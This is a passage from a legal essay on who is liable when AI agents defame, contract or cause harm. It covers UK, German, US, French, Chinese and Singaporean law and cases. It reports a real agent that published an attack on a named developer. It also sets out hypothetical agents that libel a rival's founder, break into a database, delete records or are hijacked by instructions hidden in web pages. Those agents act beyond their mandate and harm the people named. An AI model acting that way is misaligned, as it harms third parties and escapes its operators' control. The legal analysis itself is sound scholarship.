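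In the final Statement, a person is a publisher if they have "participated in, or authorised" the publication. The taskforce called this highly fact-specific, but said liability is more likely if the person manually reviews the AI's output before it goes out, or deliberately deploys the AI to publish statements to the public in the course of their business. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law part 2*, the clearest case may be a commercial publisher that uses AI to write for its website. A developer that only licensed its general-purpose model and had no part in publishing the statement is at the other end of the scale.

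### Did Rathbun's operator publish the attack?

According to the operator, nobody reviewed the entry. The operator deliberately set up an agent to publish statements publicly, telling it to make a website and blog often, but did so as an experiment and not, as far as anyone knows, in the course of a business. So neither of the taskforce's two facts is fully present.

The operator might still have authorised the entry. They supplied the blog, set its general subject, and told the agent to include its dealings with other programmers on GitHub and to respond to them without asking. The operator can argue, as the newspaper owners did in *Holbrook*, that a general authority does not cover a libel. But *Holbrook* was a criminal case, and the owners had appointed a human editor with his own judgement and reputation. An operator who lets software decide what to publish has less reason to assume that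 it will stay within the law, particularly if the software can rewrite its own instructions.

The operator's conduct after publication may be easier to challenge. In *Byrne v Deane* (1937), a case about a verse pinned up in a golf club, the Court of Appeal accepted that people who control a noticeboard can become publishers of what somebody else put on it if they leave it there. The operator controlled the server the agent ran on and heard about the negative reaction soon after the entry appeared, but the entry stayed up. A court would need to know whether the operator had by then read it, or at least knew that it attacked a named person, and the operator's statement does not make that clear. If they did know, their autonomy defence covers only the period before they found out.

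Manual review makes an operator more likely to be a publisher, so on that point alone an operator is better off not reviewing its agent's posts. Companies largely lose this advantage because the taskforce also considers whether the operator was acting for its business. The subscription company gave its agent a blog for business purposes, so it will struggle to deny that it published the false claim about its rival's founder. It could reply that its objective was to win back customers, not to publish anything, but it chose to supply the blog. A private hobbyist who reads none of the agent's posts has a much better chance of not being treated as their publisher.

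### German courts treat the words as the company's own

German courts have gone further on this question because they have had cases to decide. German law distinguishes between direct and indirect "interferers" with someone's rights. A direct interferer makes the unlawful statement or adopts it. An indirect interferer, such as an ordinary search engine, only helps to spread what others have written and normally has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. A court can order either one to stop even if they are not at fault, but damages generally require intent or negligence.

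In February 2024, the regional court in Kiel applied this to a website that automatically compiled company information from official notices. The software had assigned a notice to the wrong firm, so the site wrongly reported that the firm faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that no human had been involved. The court held the operator directly liable because it had chosen to publish using this software and had to answer for the software's mistakes, and ordered it not to repeat the statement. The case did not involve a language model. This makes the ruling more useful for agents, because the court relied on the choice to publish automatically and not on anything specific to AI.

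The Hamburg regional court reached a similar result in LG Hamburg (2025). Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users from its own account on the social network X. In August 2025, it posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, with a "high share" of federal funds. Campact denied receiving any. The court said it made no difference that an AI had written the post, and that users would give it particular weight because Grok presented its answers as based on facts. The court held that xAI, as operator of the account, was responsible for the statement and had adopted it as its own by presenting it there. It prohibited the statement, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

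The Hamburg decision is short, and the court issued it in urgent proceedings without a hearing. xAI offered no evidence that the claim was true, and nobody seriously tested the argument that an account operator adopts whatever its AI posts.

In LG München I (2026), two related publishing companies complained about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. Searches for one company's name with the German word for "scam", a term Google's search box had suggested, produced summaries that began "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and to businesses they had nothing to do with. The first source listed, a law firm's article, did not mention them. The publishers complained in early February, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

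Google argued that it only displayed other people's information. The court disagreed because the summaries had their own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it had to accept the results as its own. Google also argued that users could check the links. The court answered that a newspaper is liable for a misleading front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it.

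The judges also considered who else the publishers could have sued. The writers of the linked pages had never made the statement. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have had no effective remedy against anyone for statements that were less obviously false. This is close to the liability gap that worries the Law Commission, and the court closed it by holding the company that ran the AI responsible.

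Automation also weakened Google's free-speech argument. German law strongly protects a human commentator's harsh opinions, even poorly reasoned ones. The court gave Google's summary less weight because an algorithm produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction.

The court prohibited eight sets of claims about one company and seven about the other, with fines of up to €250,000, and refused to limit the order to Germany. Google said the summaries had since changed, but the court was not convinced that the old claims would never come back. The ruling isn't final, and Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. Other courts have moved in the same direction under competition law. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle in 2025, and that the higher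 regional court in Hamm recognised a parallel duty in May 2026 in a decision that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice.

None of these defendants ran an agent with an open-ended goal, but the Hamburg reasoning applies easily to an agent that posts from an account its operator set up, and the Munich reasoning depends on control over the system, not knowledge of the output. An operator who only rents a model could argue that the developer controls the algorithms, but the operator decides whether the agent may post at all.

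### An American court asks about fault

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT produced a false summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl soon established that the summary was wrong and never published it.

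The judge gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favor without a trial. First, Riehl had seen warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and that it could not open the document, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it acted with the "actual malice" he had to prove as a public figure. The judge refused to treat releasing a fallible chatbot as negligent in itself, because that would amount to liability without fault. Third, Walters had suffered no harm, since the only reader did not believe the summary.

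The result has little bearing on an agent that posts to the public. Shambaugh's attacker had many readers, and some believed it. The judge's approach to fault matters more, because an American claimant normally has to prove at least negligence, whoever counts as the publisher. A claimant could cite the instruction not to ask, the missing review and the six days of inaction as evidence of negligence.

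An operator might also invoke Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) argues that this does not protect companies whose software composes new statements, because no third party made those statements. That seems the better reading for agents too. The operator would have to identify another information content provider, which the statute defines as a person or entity, and the agent is neither.

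### The EU exception for texts with an editor

When text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer, roughly the operator, to disclose if an AI generated or manipulated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under Article 113, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. The Act does not decide who is liable for a libel.

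Under the EU AI Act, an operator who lets an agent post unread has to label its texts on matters of public interest as AI-generated. The exemption requires human review or editorial control, and also a person or company with editorial responsibility, so a company cannot avoid the label by naming an editor who reads nothing. The company itself can hold that responsibility, whereas Swedish press law requires a named human.

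Labelling text as AI-generated does not protect the operator from a defamation claim. Google lost even though a heading identified its summaries as AI overviews. LG München I also noted that the only remedy the AI Act adds for an injured party, beyond those in national law, is a complaint to a supervisory authority. In the EU, human review helps a company avoid having to label the text, but under the UK taskforce's test it is one of the facts that point towards liability.

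Article 50(4) would have changed almost nothing for Rathbun's operator. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity, and the experiment may well have been one. A complaint about one volunteer's decision might not count as a matter of public interest either. And the agent had never hidden that it was an AI, so readers would have learned nothing new from a label.

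### Could an editor answer for an agent?

Unlike these rules, a responsible-editor rule on the Swedish model would give Shambaugh a defendant who cannot plead ignorance, so the deleted server would matter much less. For companies, the rule would add little to what German courts already do when an injured party wants a false statement taken down. It would add more when the party seeks damages, where fault still counts.

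In the week of the attack, the technology site Ars Technica, which has editors, covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never said or written. As Shambaugh recounts, the site then admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 comments followed. Readers knew whom to blame for the quotations, but they could find out nothing about the person behind MJ Rathbun.

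An anonymous hobbyist will not register an editor. Anybody with a rented server and a GitHub account can launch an agent from almost anywhere, and a legislature can hardly impose deemed knowledge on a person nobody can find. Rathbun's operator came forward voluntarily but stayed anonymous. Shambaugh proposes starting with rules for identifying agents, tracing them to their owners and making platforms enforce both. Operators could also easily recruit a front man to register as editor, as German newspapers did with their sitting editors, and the same person could serve for a hundred agents.

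An agent that works for 59 hours without a break produces more text than one person can read. The French test points to a partial answer. A blog entry, unlike live speech, exists in a fixed form before anyone sees it, so software can hold it until a human approves it. An editor could also skip routine posts about bug fixes and read only those that name a real person, which would have included MJ Rathbun's entry.

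This works for a company blog, where a short delay does little harm. It doesn't work for a service like AI Overviews, which writes a new text for each search. An editor responsible for all of those texts would be presumed to know what they said, though no human could have read them all. The Munich judges avoided this problem by suggesting that Google could automatically check its summaries against the pages they cite. That duty falls on the company that runs the system, and a named editor would have no real part in it.

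## Can an operator be liable for an agent as an employer is for staff?

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even those it never saw. A delivery company cannot watch its drivers, but if one of them carelessly injures a cyclist on a round, the company is liable even if it hired, trained and supervised that driver well. An operator who gives an AI agent a goal and never reads the results is in a similar position, but vicarious liability is hard to apply because it requires a wrong committed by another person, and an AI agent is not a person.

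### From the wrong to the job

To hold a defendant vicariously liable, a claimant has to show that somebody committed a wrong, that the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or in a similar position, and that the wrong was closely connected with the job. The leading English authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), in which a member of the congregation sued the organisation because an elder had raped her in 1990. Lord Burrows, with whom the other four judges agreed, explained that the wrongdoer owed the duty and broke it, and the law makes the defendant pay as well, even though it has broken no duty of its own.

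Once there is a wrong, judges compare the wrongdoer's relationship with the defendant to employment. They may consider whether the work is paid, how integral it is to the organisation, how far the defendant controls it, whom it benefits, and how people are appointed and removed. The elder was unpaid, but he carried out the organisation's work within its hierarchy, and it could remove him. The court held that his position was "akin to employment". It had earlier reached the same result for a prisoner who negligently dropped a heavy bag of rice on someone while working in a prison kitchen.

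The claim failed because the wrong was not closely enough connected with the job. Judges ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that they can fairly treat it as done in the course of the work. The elder was at home and was not acting as an elder. The trial judge had found that the victim would probably have ended the friendship earlier if he had not been an elder, but Lord Burrows held that such a causal link is not enough.

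American courts apply a similar rule, set out in section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Restatement is an unofficial summary of judge-made law that courts often follow. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the "scope of employment", which covers assigned work and any conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

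Lord Burrows said a core reason for these rules is that whoever benefits from the work of people integrated into its organisation should bear the cost of the wrongs they commit in doing it. That reason applies just as well to an operator who profits from an agent. But he also held that in most cases judges should apply the tests without returning to the policy behind them, so an operator who doesn't meet the tests would normally escape liability even if the policy applies.

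### Who chooses the method?

Most employers set goals and leave much of the method to their staff. A sales manager tells the team to win back customers without dictating every call. According to an old formula that Lord Burrows quoted, an employer is liable for an unauthorised way of doing an authorised act. The company that typed "win back lapsed subscribers" therefore cannot distinguish itself from an ordinary employer by saying it never told the agent how to do it.

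Control over the method matters for a different reason. It separates employees from independent contractors, for whose wrongs a business is not normally liable. Under section 7.07, a worker counts as an employee if the business directs how they do the job or has the right to, even if it never uses that right. A householder, for example, has the right to tell a plumber which tap to mend but not how to mend it.

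English judges put more weight on whether the worker runs their own business. Barclays Bank sent job applicants to a doctor for medical examinations. It booked the appointments and supplied the form, but the doctor charged a fee per report, saw applicants at his own house and did most of his work for others. Applicants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that the bank was not vicariously liable, because he was a contractor.

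On either test, an AI agent looks more like an employee. The operator can rewrite its instructions, take away its tools or switch it off, and the agent has no customers or profits of its own. An operator may object that nobody controls how a language model arrives at an output. English hospitals had some success with a similar argument, that no manager could direct a surgeon's technique, until the Court of Appeal held a hospital liable for its medical staff in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951).

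The developer, by contrast, sells to many customers and decides for itself how to build the product. In most arrangements that makes it a contractor, so the operator is not vicariously liable for its carelessness, even though the developer is a legal person that can commit a wrong.

### The reporter who described a woman he had not met

In *Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing* (1974), the US Supreme Court showed how far an employer can be liable for an employee's conduct. In December 1967, a bridge over the Ohio River collapsed and killed 44 people, including Melvin Cantrell. Joseph Eszterhas, a reporter for the Cleveland *Plain Dealer*, later suggested a follow-up story for its Sunday magazine. The magazine's editor approved the idea and told him the magazine would run the story if it was good.

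Eszterhas and a photographer visited the family for 60 to 90 minutes while Cantrell's widow, Margaret, was out. But the published story described the expression on her face and implied that she had refused to talk about what had happened. It also misrepresented how poor the family was. She and her son sued over its false portrayal of them, and the trial judge told the jury that the plaintiffs could win only if the falsehoods were knowing or reckless. The jury found for the family.

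An appeals court overturned the verdict, finding no evidence that the publishing company knew of the inaccuracies. The Supreme Court restored the verdict against the company and the reporter, with one justice dissenting. The Court reasoned that Eszterhas must have known that Mrs Cantrell had not been there, and that the jury could find that he wrote the story within the scope of his employment. The company was therefore liable for his knowing falsehoods. The photographer was not liable, because his pictures were accurate and nobody had shown that he had any part in the text.

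The editor had given Eszterhas little more than a subject and a condition. Reading the story before publication would not have exposed the invention, since only someone who had been at the house could know that Mrs. Cantrell was out. Ten years earlier, in *Sullivan*, the Court had required that the people responsible for the publication have the guilty knowledge themselves, but in *Cantrell* one employee's knowledge was enough to make the company liable.

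If an AI agent had written the same story from the same brief, the family would have suffered the same humiliation, but there would have been no reporter who knew the truth. A court would therefore have had no employee's wrong or guilty mind to attribute to the company. Under this rule, a newspaper that replaced Eszterhas with software would have reduced its liability while printing the same falsehoods.

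### Germany lets the employer prove its care; France does not

Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, in the English text published by LawEuro, anyone who "uses another person to perform a task" must pay for damage the worker unlawfully causes while carrying it out. The law presumes that the employer was careless. The employer can avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care in choosing the worker and, where it had to supply equipment or direct the work, in doing that too. It also avoids liability if the damage would have happened even with that care. A claimant who has a contract with the employer can often rely instead on section 278, which makes a party answer for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own.

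An operator that chose a well-tested agent could probably prove careful selection, but careful direction would be harder to prove if the operator never saw the agent's outputs. Section 831 requires the worker to have acted unlawfully but not to have been at fault. This would suit software, because a court would not have to decide whether a machine was careless. But the section covers only the acts of "another person", so a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to software by analogy.

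Article 1242 of France's Civil Code, as given in French Business Law's *Article 1242 of the French Civil Code*, makes parents liable for their children, craftsmen for their apprentices and employers for their staff. Parents and craftsmen can avoid liability by proving that they could not have prevented the harm, but employers cannot use that defence.

The leading French case is the Cour de cassation's *Société d'assurances La Cité v. Héro* (1988). Héro, an inspector for an insurance company who sold policies door to door, persuaded a Mme Guyot to take out several and embezzled the money she paid. The company argued that he had used his position for his own purposes. The court held that an employer escapes liability only if the employee acted outside his functions, without authority and for purposes unrelated to his role. Héro had been doing his job when he received the money, so the company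 was liable for the embezzlement.

An employer must meet all three conditions to escape liability, and a commentary published with the translation describes how rarely this happens. A cleaning company, for example, was liable for a theft that one of its workers committed during working hours on the premises he was cleaning. Employers are not liable, however, if the victim knew that the worker was acting for himself. The criminal judges also excused security firms whose guards stole or burned what they were supposed to protect, which is surprising because the customers had hired the guards to prevent exactly that.

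French law may also allow a claim that does not depend on the agent being a person. Article 1242 makes people liable for "things in one's custody" as well, and since a judgment of 1930 custodians have not been able to escape liability by proving that they took care. An operator uses and controls its agent, so a French claimant could argue that the agent is a thing in the operator's custody. Judges developed this rule mainly for physical objects such as cars, and its application to software is unsettled.

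### No person, no wrong

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejected vicarious liability for AI in both the draft and final versions of its Legal Statement. The barrister Anirudh Mandagere summarises the reasoning in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026): an AI is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a tort for which somebody else would be vicariously liable. This follows from Lord Burrows's explanation of the doctrine.

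American law contains the same obstacle. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one "person" agrees that another "person" will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it is not an agent in this sense. It therefore cannot be an employee under section 7.07, which defines an employee as a kind of agent.

The objection is weaker if it only means that nobody can sue the agent. According to case summaries from the University of Texas School of Law's *Responsibility for the conduct of others*, France's highest court decided in *Costedoat* (2000) that employees who stay within the mission their employer gave them are not personally liable, though the employer still is. So a legal system can make an employer pay for a wrong even when the claimant has no case against the worker who committed it. But a court would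 first have to decide what it means for software to commit a wrong, a question that doesn't arise with a human worker, whose conduct a judge can call careless.

### Careless employees and duties that stay put

A company can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses AI. In most companies, somebody chose the agent, connected it to the email account and typed the objective. If a marketing manager launched the subscription agent after ignoring a warning that it invents facts, the company may be liable for the manager's negligence, even if the directors knew nothing. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it and why they agreed with its answer. A doctor who simply copied a wrong diagnosis from a tool could be negligent, in which case the hospital would be liable for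 the doctor.

This route fails if the manager took reasonable care, however much harm the agent did, because there is then no negligence for which the company could be liable. It also requires the operator to have staff. MJ Rathbun's operator appears to have worked alone, so Shambaugh could rely only on the operator's own conduct.

An employer can also be negligent itself, apart from any vicarious liability, if it chooses or supervises a worker badly. A legal textbook on H2O, an open casebook site, gives the example of a pizza business that hires someone it knows drives blindfolded.

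A non-delegable duty, which stays with its holder whoever or whatever does the work, offers the victim more. The taskforce's final Statement covers this subject, which the draft omitted. Mandagere lists the Statement's examples: an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, a hospital's duty to its patients, and the duties of those whose work on a highway endangers its users. If an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool and a defect in it harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the Trust undertook to provide. Mishcon de Reya report that the party owing such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Trust could then claim a contribution from the party actually at fault under the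 Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

Liability is less clear if nobody was at fault. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a pupil injured in a swimming lesson that contractors ran for her school. The UK Supreme Court listed the features of a non-delegable duty of this kind, including that the contractor was negligent in the task the school had delegated. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour although its developer built and tested it properly, the Trust could argue that no one was careless. A patient would reply that the Trust owed careful diagnosis and that a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour.

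Non-delegable duties also cover few people. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that a local authority was vicariously liable for foster parents who abused a child, but had not breached a non-delegable duty. The subscription company has no relationship with the founder its agent libelled and has undertaken nothing towards her. The former subscriber and the partner company would do better to rely on their contracts, or on the rules that treat the output of a company's systems as the company's own statements.

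### Treating the agent as if it were an employee

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, proposed in *Employed Algorithms* (2023) that a company should be liable for harm caused by an algorithm it "employs" as if a human employee had done the same thing. A company would employ an algorithm if it had substantial control over it and gained substantial benefits from it. Diamantis argued that companies could otherwise shed liability by automating jobs, which is the problem with the imaginary agent in *Cantrell*. His definition would easily cover the subscription company, and could also cover a developer that kept control of the system and earned money from each use.

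Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin instead argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should use objective standards, because AI programs act on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them but lack the intentions on which much of the law depends. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or apply a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care or strict liability. The people behind the program would have to meet that standard, and they should not be able to lower it by using a machine instead of a human.

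This approach works well for negligence, which courts already judge by an objective standard. It works less well where a claimant must prove an actual state of mind. The *Sullivan* rule, for example, requires that somebody actually knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A court that presumed a machine had such doubts would be relaxing a constitutional protection for speech as well as filling a gap in employment law.

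Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts draw evidence from how an AI system operates. Its goal-directedness would stand in for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A diagram of causes would then help divide blame among developers, those who adapted the model, operators and users. Mukherjee and Chang describe their method as a fiction for looking past the system's autonomy to the human choices behind it, and they don't want to make AI a legal person.

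Roman law offers a precedent. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but a master could be liable for business they conducted. He was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, and otherwise liable up to the value of the fund he had given the enslaved person to manage. An operator's liability could likewise depend on the budget it gave its agent. But these rules concerned transactions, so they would help the subscriber who was promised a refund more than the founder whose reputation was damaged.

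In a modern example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang think the user might avoid liability, because a general request does not show that the user knew about the copying, and the user may lack the "right and ability to supervise" that copyright law requires for vicarious liability. The second point seems too generous, because someone who chose not to look at an agent's work, and could have stopped it at any time, may well have been able to supervise it.

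Of the three proposed kinds of evidence, the safety architecture is the easiest to use. A court can find out whether anybody built a check that would have stopped blog posts about named people. But the absence of a check is evidence of the operator's or developer's own negligence, and a claimant could use it without any new legal theory. Goal-directedness proves much less, because the subscription agent was pursuing customers both when it libelled the founder and when it sent out an honest advertisement.

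Maarten Herbosch, an assistant professor at KU Leuven in Belgium, argues against starting from the agent's behaviour. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) treats AI agents as closer to traditional products. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply and spread the cost through their prices. In Herbosch's view, operators should answer for risks they can understand. An employment rule would make the operator pay first, even for a fault hidden in the model, and its chance of recovering the money would depend heavily on its contract with the developer. Herbosch accepts that the law may need to give more weight to the agent's own behaviour as AI improves. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) covers only systems built for specific tasks, while Luna, the agent that hires staff and runs a shop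 in San Francisco, already does a broader job.

### What would "scope of employment" mean for software?

If courts treated agents as employees, they would have to decide which of an agent's actions belong to its job. For human employees, motive often decides this. In 2016, the UK Supreme Court held the supermarket chain Morrisons liable for a petrol station worker who abused a customer, followed him to his car and attacked him. In 2020, it held that Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who published staff payroll data to harm the company. American courts rely on motive even more. Geistfeld (2024) describes a rule that an employee's wrong is outside the job if the employee's reasons were wholly personal, which almost always prevents victims of workplace sexual assault from recovering damages from the employer.

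An AI agent has no private life, and the law does not treat it as having grudges, so a court could instead ask whether its action served the objective. The libel of the founder would then be within the agent's job, because it was a way of winning customers, whatever the company's own rules said. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company was liable when one of its drivers obstructed a rival bus and caused an accident, even though it had told its drivers not to obstruct rivals.

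Liability for the database is harder to decide. If the agent broke in to find former subscribers' addresses, it was serving the objective, and the company would be liable. If it deleted the records for no reason anyone can find, the company could argue that this was an independent course of conduct, and its defence would be stronger the more senseless the deletion was.

A court could also define the job by the agent's permissions, meaning the accounts, tools and data the operator gave it. The older American test, which Employer-Employee Law's *Section 23 Restatement (Second) of Agency* (2008) summarises, includes limits of time and place, and permissions are the nearest equivalent for software that has no office hours. But an agent that finds a security weakness and uses it to break into a system on its own has exceeded its permissions, so the operator would not be liable for the break-in,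 though it would still be liable for a badly worded email.

The French approach would avoid both results. An operator would be liable for anything an agent did with the means the operator had given it, unless the victim knew the agent was not acting for the operator. This would include cases where an outsider hijacked the agent by hiding instructions in a web page it read. The justification is that the operator gave an easily deceived system access to other people's data, though an operator might think it unfair to pay for an outsider's trick.

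### How careful would the agent have to be?

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, which for most accidents means carelessness. Judges would therefore need a standard for the agent's work, and the obvious one is that of a reasonably competent human in the same job. English law does not lower the standard for beginners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal judged a learner driver by the standard of a competent one. Mills & Reeve likewise report that, according to the Legal Statement, AI does not lower the standard expected of professionals. A competent copywriter would have checked a damaging claim about a rival's founder before publishing it, so the subscription agent fell below that standard.

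The alternative is to compare the agent with other AI systems, which would excuse any mistake they all make. If every available model sometimes invents facts, an operator could call an invented fact normal performance, and the founder would get nothing.

The choice also matters when an agent makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose the subscription agent sends 20,000 emails and 20 of them contain a careless error that costs the reader money, while human staff would have made 60 such errors. If a court judges each email separately, as it would with an employee, the company has to compensate 20 people. If the court judges the system as a whole, the agent was more careful than the staff it replaced, and all 20 people may go uncompensated. An employer gets no credit for an employee's good record, since one careless act by an excellent driver is enough to make the company liable.

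Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should be held to a lower standard because they replaced a human with a machine supports judging each email separately. The principle is harder to apply to work that employees never did, such as writing a new summary for each of millions of searches, because there is no competent human to compare the software with.

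## When is the agent's decision treated as the company's own?

Under attribution, a court treats what an AI agent produced as the company's own statement, contract or decision, just as it would treat a letter on the company's headed paper, and then asks whether the company is liable for it. The court therefore does not have to decide what it means for software to act carelessly, as it would if it compared the agent with an employee.

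Courts have attributed software's output to companies in disputes over an air fare and some cryptocurrency trades, but a court in China has refused to do so for a chatbot's promise. Attribution alone does not make anyone liable, because a false statement may harm nobody, or cause harm the law does not compensate.

### The airline and its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot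 had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The airline had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

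This settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found that an airline owes its customers a duty of care, and that customers need not check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and Rivers found, on little evidence, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. An operator with good testing records would have had more evidence that it took reasonable care.

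Moffatt won 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling low-level and its analysis superficial. The ruling binds no court, and Air Canada barely defended itself. Even so, its central point, that a company cannot disown its chatbot's answers, is hard to fault. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability for wrong information by taking down its fixed pages and leaving only the chatbot.

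### A chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a chatbot's promise to pay compensation. On 29 June 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college, and it described a campus that did not exist. According to the legal newspaper 浙江法治报 (2026), when he told the chatbot it was wrong, it repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if its information proved false. When he showed it the college's own admissions page, it acknowledged the error and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company that built and ran the chatbot.

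The court dismissed the claim because an AI has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding declaration of intent, either for itself or as the company's messenger, agent or representative. Sixth Tone reports that the court also found that the company had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

The first reason is too broad on its own. The software behind an online shop has no legal personality either, yet its order confirmations bind the shop. Under China's 2018 E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party using the system. The second reason better explains the result. The provider ran a question-answering service, had given the chatbot no power to pay compensation, and had done nothing to suggest that the chatbot had that power.

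Liang also claimed that the false information itself had wronged him. The court required fault for this claim. According to a later report in 浙江法治报, the court held that the provider had to warn users prominently about the system's limits and use the industry's usual technical measures to make its answers more accurate. The provider had done both, and the court found no harm to Liang's rights. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

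The Moffatt and Liang cases are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Moffatt asked a chatbot on an airline's website about that airline's fares, while Liang asked a general chatbot about a college its provider didn't run. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce drew a similar line for false statements. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, an organisation may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, adopts the chatbot's statements as its own, or designs or deploys it negligently.

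American lawyers reach much the same conclusion through the law of authority. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask about an agent's actual authority, which the operator gives through its instructions and settings, and its apparent authority, which depends on what the operator's conduct leads outsiders reasonably to believe. Strictly, these rules cover only agents who are legal persons, so courts would have to apply them to AI agents by analogy. Apparent authority would help the former subscriber whom the subscription company's agent promised a refund. The company's policy forbade the refund, but she could not see the policy, and the offer came from the company's own email account and was of a kind that companies often make.

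The firm also suggests that an operator that repeatedly lets an agent do a kind of task without intervening may have given it implied authority to continue. On this view, not reading the outputs gradually widens what the agent may do in the operator's name. Ratification, or approving an act afterwards, instead requires the operator to know what it is accepting, so an operator that has read none of the outputs has not ratified the agent's acts.

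### Contracts that no human has seen

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, no person on either side knew that a contract had been made until after it had been carried out. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and placed most of the standing buy and sell orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program, which stopped placing orders in ether and bitcoin. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

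With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. That offer came from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's software could no longer find enough orders to work out a price, so it used a fallback price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had set in advance. The fallback was 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. In 13 trades, the customers paid more than 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which was worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

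Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine mainly argued that the trades had never been valid, because the two customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 was taking advantage of it.

The majority held that all the trades were contracts, although nobody on either side had known they would happen or on what terms. The judges relied on an English case about insurance software that issued policies without referring back to the insurer. The parties had chosen to trade through algorithms without bargaining for a right to review the result, so the court would not give them one afterwards. The majority upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 but overturned a separate finding of breach of trust. The trial judge had declined to order Quoine to hand the bitcoin back because its price had risen so far, and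 had left the amount of damages to be decided later.

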